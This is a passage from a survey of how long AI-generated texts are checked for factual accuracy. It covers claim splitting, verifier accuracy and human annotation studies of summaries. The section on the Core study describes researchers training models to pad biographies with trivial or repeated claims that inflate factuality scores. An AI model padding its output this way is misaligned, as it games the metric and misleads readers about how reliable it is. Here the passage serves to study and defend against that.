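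A claim can also lose important context when it is extracted from a text. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a search may turn up his opposition to regulating AI and make the claim seem false. Metropolitansky and Larson checked each claim both as extracted and with all its context restored. Across four methods and two search engines, the verdict differed for 11.5–13.5% of the claims. Some of these differences may be due more to chance in the search results than to the missing context. The verdict can also depend on how finely a method splits the text.

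### Current practice

Researchers in 2026 largely use the earlier methods as templates for newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the text-splitting model to produce claims that suit the labelling model, and *CREDENCE* (2026) repairs claim lists afterwards. The labelling model in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) marks each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, which separates false claims from unverifiable ones.

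People mostly audit claims that a model has extracted from a text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 such claims with the responses they came from. Only one misrepresented its response, and 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text.

AI companies also count claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts three measures for GPT-5 and older models. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, 4.8% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim, and responses had an average of 7.2 correct claims. The second measure partly makes up for the assumption that all claims matter equally. On the biography prompts from FActScore, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows a 1.0% error rate for the same model. People who check such texts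 now have to find much rarer errors than Min and colleagues' freelancers did.

### LongEval: judging clauses or whole summaries

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, studied human evaluation in which annotators judge small units. They first surveyed 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, that tested summarization systems on datasets whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. Of these papers, 101 included no human evaluation, and another 17 had people evaluate only short summaries. Among the other 44 papers, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole, and only six used smaller units. Twelve of the 44 reported how well their annotators agreed, and two released the raw labels. Twenty papers mentioned that human evaluation of long summaries was slow, difficult or expensive.

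Krishna and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words (from the SQuALITY dataset) and biomedical articles of about 3,100 words (from PubMed). Models wrote most of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. Three annotators rated the faithfulness of each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. Three annotators also judged every unit, usually a clause, as faithful or not, and the share of faithful units became the summary's score. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

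| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

For the third row, the researchers prevented the models from copying six consecutive words from the article. Both approaches ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause scores had narrower margins of error.

Splitting summaries into clauses may not explain all of the increase in agreement between raters. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary ratings from an earlier study, and the people who judged clauses also saw highlighted passages from the source. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic, since averaging many yes-or-no verdicts smooths out individual mistakes. People can also agree that a clause is wrong while disagreeing about whether the summary deserves 60 or 80 out of 100.

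To find out whether annotators could do less work, Krishna and colleagues recalculated the scores from a random selection of each annotator's verdicts. When they used half of the clauses, the summaries stayed in nearly the same order, but the spread between annotators' scores rose by 30–40%. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.89. For the PubMed summaries, scores based on 30% of the clauses or fewer varied more between annotators than whole-summary ratings did.

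Checking only a sample of the claims makes sense for grading systems but not for clearing a report for use. Someone who checks a random half of the claims will, on average, skip half of the errors. Krishna and colleagues warned that partial annotation might not work for summaries with very few errors, but they saw no problem at the time because AI summaries contained many. If 1% of claims are wrong, a random half of a 60-claim biography will usually contain no errors.

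### Highlighting the evidence

Checkers spend much of their time looking for the relevant passage in the source, so software that highlights it ought to help. Krishna and colleagues tested eight matching programs on 125 clauses from human-written summaries. The best, SuperPAL, placed the right source sentence among its first three suggestions 61% of the time.

They then planted errors in 50 clauses by changing names and other details or adding negations, and adjusted the rest of each summary so that it did not reveal the error. Annotators judged these and 50 unaltered clauses. They were right 93% of the time without highlights, 92% with SuperPAL's highlights and 92% with passages the researchers had picked by hand. The median time per clause was 41, 48 and 40 seconds respectively. Highlights saved time only on the first five clauses of a summary, when annotators took 116 seconds per clause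 without highlights, 85 with SuperPAL's and 60 with the hand-picked ones. After that, they knew the source well enough to find the relevant passages themselves.

Accuracy was already at 93%, so highlights had little room to improve it, and they might help more with subtler errors. But the annotators' comments suggest a more basic limit, which is that a highlight cannot rule out support elsewhere in the document. Of five who answered a questionnaire, four found the highlights useful only sometimes, mainly when the summary was correct and close to the wording of the source. Before marking a clause as wrong, they still had to search the rest of the document. Min and colleagues had the same difficulty when they re-examined 30 claims that their freelancers had marked as unsupported. In seven cases, they could establish the error only by reading the whole Wikipedia page and finding that the fact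 was missing.

### What a list of claims cannot show

Annotators can give closer scores without finding more errors. Checkers A and B, who each found five of the ten errors in a 200-claim report, would both score it at 97.5%, when the correct score is 95%. Krishna and colleagues had no answer key for the 120 summaries, so their main result can't show whether judging clauses improves recall. They did have a key for the planted errors, but everyone in that experiment judged clauses, so no one judged whole summaries for comparison.

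The procedure cannot detect omissions because it takes its list of claims from the text itself. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Nearly everything in it is accurate, so its precision is high. F1@K penalizes a text for being short, but it counts any supported claim toward the required number, whether or not the claim is important.

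*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from a list of points that a good answer should contain. An LLM judge marks each point as met, partially met, missing or contradicted, and a contradiction lowers the score more than an omission does. This catches missing content, but whoever writes the list must know in advance what belongs in the answer, which people who ask an AI for a report on an unfamiliar subject usually don't.

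Splitting a text into separate claims can also lose the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without finding any evidence that the victory strengthened the reputation.

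A checker who judges each claim alone can also easily miss contradictions between distant passages. If a summary gives two versions of a council vote, comparing both with the minutes will expose the error. Without the minutes, a checker might search the web, find a different article supporting each version, and pass both. Even a single source can support conflicting claims. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a film director with one award for a film in a table and with several in the text. To rule out such conflicts, a checker would have to compare every pair of claims, and a report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs.

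## How the way a text is split changes the verdict

"Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" is false. Curie shared the physics prize in 1903 and won the chemistry prize in 1911. A checker who judges the whole sentence will mark it wrong. Suppose another checker first splits it into two claims:

- Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903.

Both are true. The sentence-level score is 0/1, or 0%, and the claim-level score is 2/2, or 100%.

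The split loses the information that both details belong to the same prize. In logical notation, the sentence means that there is a prize x for which

∃x (Won(Curie, x) ∧ Chemistry(x) ∧ In1903(x)).

The two claims require only that

∃x (Won(Curie, x) ∧ Chemistry(x)) and ∃y (Won(Curie, y) ∧ In1903(y)),

and x and y can be different prizes. For someone with a single Nobel Prize, x and y would have to be the same and the split would do no harm. A third claim, "Curie's chemistry prize dates from 1903", would restore the link, and the score would be 2/3, or 67%.

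Even when a split loses nothing from the text, scoring by claim and scoring by sentence can give different results. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged 4.4 claims per sentence. If 10% of the claims were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 63% of the sentences (0.9^4.4) would be entirely correct. Two checkers who agreed on every fact in a report could therefore score it at 90% if they counted claims and 63% if they counted sentences.

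Most experiments on splitting use an automatic verifier, a model that checks whether a passage supports a claim. These experiments show how a score changes when the text is split differently, but a person's verdict might not change in the same way.

### The number of claims

Researchers do not agree on when to stop splitting a text. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of "atomic" a long-standing point of contention, and uses the term for an indivisible fact about one individual or the relationship between individuals. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split the same 277 sentences into claims. Their counts differed for 66 sentences, with ChatGPT producing more claims for 48 and fewer for 18.

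Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested what this does to a score. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, split them in several ways, and ran the same automated FActScore check on every set of claims. Four of the results were:

| Way of splitting | Claims per biography | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsest instructions to a language model | 20.2 | 33.0% |
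| FActScore's own instructions | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Finest instructions to a language model | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1% |

More than doubling the number of claims left the average unchanged. The quality of the claims mattered more. Only 86% of the parser's claims followed from the original sentence, compared with 96–98% for the other three methods. For example, the parser turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", which an encyclopedia is unlikely to state. A checker who rejects such a claim penalizes the writer for the parser's mistake.

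The way a text is split also changes individual models' scores by more than it changes the averages. GPT-4's biographies scored 51.1% with the finest split and 56.1% with another set of instructions. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT whenever a language model split the text, but when the parser did, GPT-4 scored 35.6% and ChatGPT 36.8%.

Wanner and colleagues prefer the finest split because it covers more of the text and separates the details better. Even that split left the day, month and year of Alfred Hitchcock's death in a single claim. Since they had no human verdicts on the claims, they couldn't tell which score was most accurate.

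### The context each claim keeps

Splitting a text into short claims often removes the words that identify each claim's subject. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim leaves out the word "footballer", a checker can confirm it from a page about a different Ann Jansson.

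One test of whether added context helps used 726 claims from AI-generated biographies of people who share a name. Human annotators had already labelled each claim, and a verifier compared it with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. The verifier got credit only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. It judged 68.7% of the claims correctly without added context, and 73.4–76.2% after a language model had added context in one of three ways. It still missed most unsupported claims, correctly judging 22.4% of them without context and 38.8% with the most helpful kind.

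Adding too much context causes the opposite problem. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but does not describe the album as a compilation, the whole claim fails, and the checker may look for a mistake in the year. Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that each left out one such detail and sorted the resulting failures by hand. The problem affected 1.7% of claims with a restrained method of adding context and 9.6% with a freer one. In a biography with 60 claims, that would be about one claim with the restrained method and six with the freer one.

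Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, measured how adding context to claims changes the total score, using the biographies and the finest split from the claim-count study. The bare claims scored 33.0%, and the same claims with context scored 46.0%. The score reached 61.5% when they added context before splitting and then showed the verifier each claim beside its full rewritten sentence.

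In a comparison of individual claims, adding context changed about 19% of the verdicts, and changes from false to true were five times as common as the reverse. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim about Susan Sarandon. Conversely, it accepted that "the sitcom" starred Matthew Perry until the context named the wrong sitcom. Added context can also make the verifier reject a true claim. It accepted "He began his wrestling career" but rejected the claim when the added context misidentified the wrestler.

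No human verdicts show whether 33%, 46% or 61.5% is the most accurate score. Someone reading a biography of Susan Sarandon knows who "she" is, so part of the increase probably reflects a difficulty that only the verifier had. But a person who searches for a bare claim about Ann Jansson could easily land on a namesake too.

### Trivial and repeated claims

If every claim counts equally, easy claims raise the score. Suppose five of the ten claims in a biography of Curie are wrong, so it scores 50%. Adding ten claims such as "Curie was a person" would raise the score to 15/20, or 75%, even though the text still contains the same five errors.

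Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained language models to write biographies that stated the obvious or repeated easy facts in different words. Mistral, a small open model, had an automated FActScore of 54.0% for its normal biographies, 83.0% for the obvious ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious. The researchers also falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then padded them with obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

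A splitter can create the same redundancy from an ordinary sentence. Jiang and colleagues show that one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins can be split into four nested claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. If the text had given the year as 1968, three of the four claims would still be true, and the sentence would score 75%.

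Their filter, Core, selects a set of claims in which no claim implies another, and favors claims that are hard to guess. In its basic form, the weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person breathes". A claim that is nearly certain given H has a probability close to 1 and a weight close to 0. With the filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%.

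Redundancy seems to distort scores much less when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the *DnDScore* experiment, the filter reduced the bare claims from 43.5 to 24.0 per biography, but the score only moved from 33.0% to 32.3%. Repetition can duplicate false claims as well as true ones, so the effects may largely cancel out. A person checking the list would still spend time on the extra claims.

### Whether splitting makes a verifier more accurate

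Smaller claims are easier to judge, but splitting a sentence into them can make the verdict on the whole sentence less accurate, because the verifier has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier correctly passes a true sentence 90% of the time when it judges the sentence whole, and passes each of the sentence's four parts 96% of the time. If the sentence passes only when all four parts do, and mistakes are independent, it will pass 0.96^4, or about 85%, of the time.

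*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found a trade-off of this kind in automatic verifiers. It tested AlignScore and MiniCheck, both specialized fact-checking models, and GPT-4o-mini, a general language model. The table gives each verifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Text | Verifier | Judged whole | Split with FActScore's method |
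|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting a text into claims helped the weakest verifier slightly and hurt the stronger ones. Much of the harm seems to come from flawed claims. In cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after the split, Hu and colleagues found claims that left out a logical connection, used vague references, repeated one another or changed the meaning. When they had a language model review and repair the claims from the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on whole answers. With VeriScore's splitting method, which produced 5 claims per answer instead of nearly 9, its accuracy was 67.3% without repair.

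Other experiments also found no general benefit. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting each claim into two to four parts barely changed GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 (a combination of precision and recall) by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence, but made a negligible difference when every part came with the same evidence as the whole claim. On another dataset, poor-quality parts lowered F1 by 0.07.

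The best claim size may therefore depend on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a program to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewards it based on the verifier's response.

None of these experiments had people judge the same statement both whole and in parts. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 system, QABriefs, as having made crowdworkers more accurate. It splits a claim to prepare a short briefing for the person checking it, but the briefing also gives that person information, so the benefit may not come from the splitting.

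### True claims that mislead together

Chiang and Lee (2024) used human judges in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They gave language models a name shared by several people, along with passages from Wikipedia, and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer of that name was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was a different man, in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography for one man or the other, so its FActScore is 100%.

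Three freelancers labelled 300 of these biographies under two rules. Under the usual rule, a claim passed if Wikipedia supported it for anyone with that name. Under the stricter rule, the freelancers first decided how many people the text would seem to describe to a reader with no prior knowledge. They then linked each of these apparent people to one Wikipedia page, and a claim about that person passed only if that page supported it.

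| Model | Any person with the name | One person per biography |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama's score fell by 16 points, to below Tulu's. Each Llama text combined details about 1.7 real people on average but read as if it described a single person. When the two rules were automated, Llama's score fell by only about 9 points, so the automated version missed much of what the freelancers caught.

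This shows that human verdicts also depend on how the claims are grouped. It does not show how many people would notice such a mixture unprompted, because the stricter rule required the freelancers to look for it. Chiang and Lee also chose names likely to cause confusion, so drops this large are unlikely in ordinary biographies.

The two Curie claims would still pass the stricter rule, because both are true of the same woman. To catch that error, a checker has to group claims by event as well as by person. The checker also has to verify causal links separately, such as the claim that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation.

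The order of events can also suggest a false cause. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a summary puts her outing with John first, Amy seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in it took place.

Zheng and colleagues took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a language model list the events in each, shuffled the events and had the model rewrite them as a fluent story in the new order. They then tested automatic evaluators using AUC, the probability that an evaluator scores an accurate summary above an altered one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% when it judged summaries whole and 50.5% when it judged them claim by claim with FActScore's method. Three methods that judge one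 sentence at a time scored between 51.6% and 56.6%.

Reading the whole text helped only a little. In the hardest versions, where only 5–15% of event pairs were in the wrong order, GPT-4o-mini's score for whole summaries fell to 58.6%. A method that also checks the order of events outperformed the existing claim-level and sentence-level methods by more than 8%.

To check the quality of the test material, two people compared 200 of the altered summaries with the accurate versions and judged that nearly all of them differed in meaning. But a person checking an AI summary has only the source to compare it with, and Zheng and colleagues did not test how often people in that position notice a changed order.

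### Small units or large ones

Small units show where an error is. In the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867 and shared the 1903 physics prize, won the chemistry prize in 1910," only the last year is wrong. Splitting the sentence into four claims (Warsaw, 1867, the physics prize and the chemistry prize) isolates the error and gives the sentence 75% instead of zero.

Checking a text in small units can also keep a wrong detail from being accepted along with correct ones. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found in its error analysis that the verifier tended to accept a multipart claim when the evidence supported only part of it. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for checking answers to financial questions, splits answers because an unsupported figure can otherwise "hide inside a well-supported narrative", though this is a design rationale, not a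 measured result. *QuanTemp* (2024) tested automatic checking of claims about numbers and found that splitting helped most with claims that were partly right, apparently because it led to better evidence.

Partial credit matters especially for long summaries. If one inconsistent sentence is enough to label a whole summary "inconsistent", a 19-sentence summary gets the same label whether one sentence is inconsistent or all 19 are. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, examined four collections of long-document summaries in which people had labelled individual sentences or clauses. They used these labels to give each summary either a yes-or-no verdict or a score equal to its share of consistent sentences or clauses. They then ranked 11 automatic evaluators by how well they matched the verdicts and how well they matched the scores.

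The two rankings were similar on two of the collections, but mostly unrelated or even reversed on the LongEval summaries. There, the evaluator INFUSE separated consistent from inconsistent summaries better than GPT-4o did (AUC of 96.5% against 84.4%). But GPT-4o was better at tracking the continuous scores, which measure how much of a summary is consistent (correlation of 0.88 against 0.72). Both comparisons used the same human labels, so the reversal came entirely from how the researchers combined them. Zhong and Litman consider the continuous scores more reliable.

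The argument for larger units is that they preserve connections, such as which prize Curie won in 1903 or which Dick Hanley died in 1970. DeepFact, a project in which experts check research reports, uses whole sentences. The human evidence does not settle which size is better for finding errors because LongEval's main comparison of clauses with whole summaries had no answer key.

A person can use both sizes by using the list of claims to see what needs checking, then judging each claim in its original sentence. Reading the full Curie sentence, the checker has to ask whether the 1903 prize was the one for chemistry. If a summary reorders events, the full sentence may not be enough, and the checker also has to compare the order of events across the whole summary with the source.

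## Annotation studies of summaries checked against a source

Summaries are the easiest long AI texts to check for faithfulness, because all the evidence is in one document. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) made the task even easier by using stories that take only a few minutes to read. Several groups of people checked the same AI summaries, and every group missed errors that another group found.

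The researchers collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging 767 words, and had three language models summarize each one. The 96 summaries averaged 139 words. Annotators judged whether the summaries were faithful, ignoring any commentary about a story's themes.

### Three checks of the same 96 summaries

The share of summaries judged faithful depended heavily on who checked them. In an early comparison, four workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four freelancers from the hiring site Upwork judged each summary as a whole. A summary passed if at least three of the four people in a group called it faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers 45%. These figures probably cover only 33 of the summaries, since the appendix gives the same 64% and 45% for that subset. If so, the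 Mechanical Turk workers rejected only one summary.

For the main study, three Upwork freelancers judged every sentence of all 96 summaries and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence, and 35 summaries met this criterion. The freelancers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels.

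Subbiah and colleagues suspected that the freelancers had missed some inconsistencies, so they tried two other protocols. In the first, three of the researchers acted as experts. They labelled each summary as a whole and discussed every disagreement until they settled on a verdict. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. In the second, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies in each summary, and three new freelancers responded to each suggestion before judging the summary.

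The researchers then merged the results. They counted a summary as unfaithful if the first freelancers or the experts had rejected it, but they reviewed the GPT-4-assisted rejections and discarded the mistaken ones. The merged set contains 60 unfaithful summaries. The figures in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| | Found, of 60 | Found by no other group | Faithful summaries rejected |
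|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 (58%) | 2 | Not measured |
| Experts, after discussion | 43 (72%) | 4 | Not measured |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 (83%) | 6 | 15 |

Subbiah and colleagues say that the sentence-by-sentence protocol found about two thirds of the errors. The annotators who used it found 58% of the unfaithful summaries, fewer than either of the other two groups, although their agreement was by far the highest. The other groups judged whole summaries, which probably lowered their agreement. Still, three careful readers can evidently agree almost perfectly and overlook the same errors.

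The early comparison also gives some indication of whether judging smaller units helps annotators detect unfaithful summaries, which LongEval could not test because it had no answer key. In the subset of 33 summaries, 25 were unfaithful according to the merged set. Freelancers who judged whole summaries found 12 of these, and those who judged sentences found 15. The difference is small, and the second group's own verdicts helped to make the answer key.

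### Easy errors, hard errors and false ones

One of the stories is about a man preparing a Valentine's Day dinner. He repeats that "her heart was mine", and when his guest arrives, he kills her and eats her heart. One summary begins by saying that he "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". The freelancers who judged each sentence missed the error, although it is obvious once pointed out. The sentence fits the story's opening well, and a reader will notice the problem only by reinterpreting the opening in light of the ending.

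In the merged set, Subbiah and colleagues call an unfaithful summary "easy" if annotators caught it under all three protocols (20 summaries) and "hard" if they missed it under at least one (40 summaries). The protocols' results therefore differ only on the hard summaries, of which the sentence-by-sentence freelancers found 15, the experts 23 and the GPT-4-assisted freelancers 30.

Easy errors tend to concern the main events. In one story, a boy asks what will happen to his sister, but the summary says he already knows. Hard errors are often about smaller details. Only the sentence-by-sentence freelancers objected to a summary that used both male and female pronouns for a male narrator. Another summary calls a terrier "Tomorrow", but in the story the dog only believes this is its name, because a girl always says "I'll see you tomorrow" so fondly. Only the experts noticed this error. In another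 story, a man turns a woman down and his husband calls her "Karen". The summary says one man did both, which only the GPT-4-assisted group caught. Some readers would not care about a dog's name, so the number of misses partly depends on how strict the researchers were.

GPT-4's suggestions also led people to accept errors that did not exist. The instructions required GPT-4 to name a possible inconsistency in every summary, even a faithful one. For example, one summary calls a character named Hope a victim of Margaret Scott's curse. GPT-4 listed this as an error, and the freelancers agreed because the curse was aimed at Hope's father. But Hope also suffers under the curse and says that Scott "cursed me to this life". The GPT-4-assisted group rejected 65 summaries, 15 of which were faithful, for a precision of 77%.

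The type of help also seems to matter. On the subset of 33 summaries, Subbiah and colleagues gave freelancers a general critique written by Claude. These freelancers found 9 of the 25 unfaithful summaries, fewer than the 12 found without help. Another group found 16 when GPT-4 named one possible error and argued both for and against it. Freelancers given the full list of suggestions found 21. The groups were small and differed in size, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

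### Whether newer models make harder errors

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that errors will become harder to detect as models improve. The 33 summaries in the subset came from older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2), and the other 63 came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. For this comparison, the researchers used the sentence-by-sentence labels and counted an error as easy if all three freelancers rejected the sentence. The older models produced 9 unfaithful summaries with easy errors and 6 with hard ones, while the newer models produced 5 with easy errors and 15 with hard ones. With counts this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

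The merged set gives much less support. The share of unfaithful summaries that were hard rather than easy rises only from 60% (15 of 25) for the older models to 71% (25 of 35) for the newer ones. The sentence-by-sentence freelancers found nearly the same share of unfaithful summaries from both groups, 60% for the older models and 57% for the newer ones. The newer models also summarized different and longer stories, averaging 849 words instead of 610, which alone could explain a small difference.

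The GPT-4-assisted group wrongly rejected 15 faithful summaries, 14 of them from the newer models. It rejected half of the newer models' faithful summaries, compared with one of the older models' eight. A required list of errors may do more harm as real errors become rarer or subtler, but eight summaries are too few to establish a trend.

Later studies cover newer models but do not settle how often people miss errors. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), two graduate students checked summaries sentence by sentence and rechecked any confident label that at least one of five LLM judges disagreed with. They found that about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. This figure measures only how often the model makes errors.

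In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026), annotators rated summaries without knowing who had written them. Human-written summaries scored higher on faithfulness than those of all five models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, these two models' summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence, on a five-point scale. This suggests that current models' errors appear in text that reads better than a person's. The annotators still evidently noticed some lack of faithfulness, but their ratings cannot show how many individual errors they missed.

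### Errors in summaries that people had passed

Other datasets also contain errors that the original annotators missed. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined DeFacto, a collection of short news summaries, in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They had a language model suggest as many errors as possible, then judged the suggestions themselves. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that annotators had labelled consistent with the article, and dropped another 181 summaries from the collection because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real.

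The total number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier list included about 76% of the errors now known. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original annotators, who were asked to explain errors so that someone could revise the summary, not to list every one. The 128 summaries are better evidence because the annotators had found no errors in them.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, propose one reason that people pass such summaries. Under the usual rule, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but they suspected that annotators pass a summary if most of it is right. To test this, they had five language models score each sentence, then compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with the average and the lowest sentence scores. If people followed the rule, their verdicts should track the lowest score.

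In one collection, people's verdicts tracked the average sentence score more closely than the lowest, whichever of the five models judged the sentences. In two others, this was true for only three of the models. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in a fourth collection, HaluEval, but Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about people. The comparison depends on the models judging sentences well, because one false alarm changes the lowest score much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the models by hand and found their error rates low enough for the test.

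They also reviewed sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had passed. In the three collections with human labels, 37 of 51 such sentences were unfaithful. The annotators may have missed these errors, or seen them and thought them too minor to matter. Verdicts on each sentence can distinguish these two cases, but a single verdict on the whole summary can't.

### Sources as long as a book

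Checking a summary of a book is much more expensive, mainly because someone has to read the book. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this cost by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 26 books, nearly all novels, averaged about 121,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), or roughly 90,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a book of that length takes about six hours to read, and its summary takes about two minutes.

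Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. Fourteen annotators labelled the claims as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could. They had a searchable copy but were not expected to reread it. Annotating the five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim, and cost $200. That is $40 per summary, whereas Subbiah and colleagues paid each freelancer about $1 per short-story summary.

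Depending on the model, the annotators rated between 69% and 91% of the claims as faithful, and they found only four or five of the 130 summaries entirely faithful (the paper gives both numbers). The study can't show how many errors they missed. A second reader checked 115 claims from two of the books and agreed with the first on 91% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. The other 24 books each had only one annotator. Someone who read a novel months ago for pleasure may also accept a false detail that fits the plot as they remember it, much as people can miss the error when asked how many animals Moses took on the Ark.

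Readers can catch some errors, such as a wrong number of coins, by checking a single passage, but other errors require knowledge of the whole book. Kim and colleagues examined 205 unfaithful claims and found that 37% contradicted something the book states directly, while 50% required indirect reasoning. In one summary, a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. This confrontation never happens in the book, but no single passage can prove that. Another summary calls a mostly linear story non-linear. One annotator said that for claims about style, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

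In their comments on whole summaries, the annotators also reported important omissions in 52% to 85% of the summaries, depending on the model, and problems with the order of events in 33% to 62%. A reader who does not know the book is unlikely to notice an omission.

*LongNovel* (2026) describes a set of tests with sources of four lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The sources are consecutive chapters from 29 Chinese books and from BookSum, an existing collection of English literature. To obtain some of the faulty summaries, the researchers had models write summaries, two other models score them, and a third give a final verdict. For the rest, they had models take human-written summaries and plant eight types of error, including wrong names, wrong numbers, false causes and events in the wrong order.

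In one example from *LongNovel*, an unnamed narrator kneels before his master's grave for three thousand years. A later chapter introduces a man called Su Qin, and in the faulty summary he is the one who knelt there. A checker who searches for the grave will find the right scene and may stop there. Only a checker who keeps track of who is speaking across many chapters can notice the error.

The models tested on the collection had particular trouble with the order of events. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the order errors. The two people who checked 204 of the test summaries also agreed less on order errors (a kappa of 0.82) than on wrong numbers (1.00), although there were only 34 cases of order errors and 22 of wrong numbers. They had no time limit and saw each faulty summary beside a faithful one, so their task was mostly to compare the two. Their overall agreement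 of 0.902 therefore doesn't measure how many errors a person would miss with only the summary and the novel.

### How many errors nobody found

Even the best of these studies can give only a minimum for the number of misses. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, the freelancers who checked summaries sentence by sentence missed at least 25 unfaithful summaries, assuming that the rejections in the merged set were correct. The number would be higher if any of the remaining 36 summaries contained an error that all three protocols overlooked.

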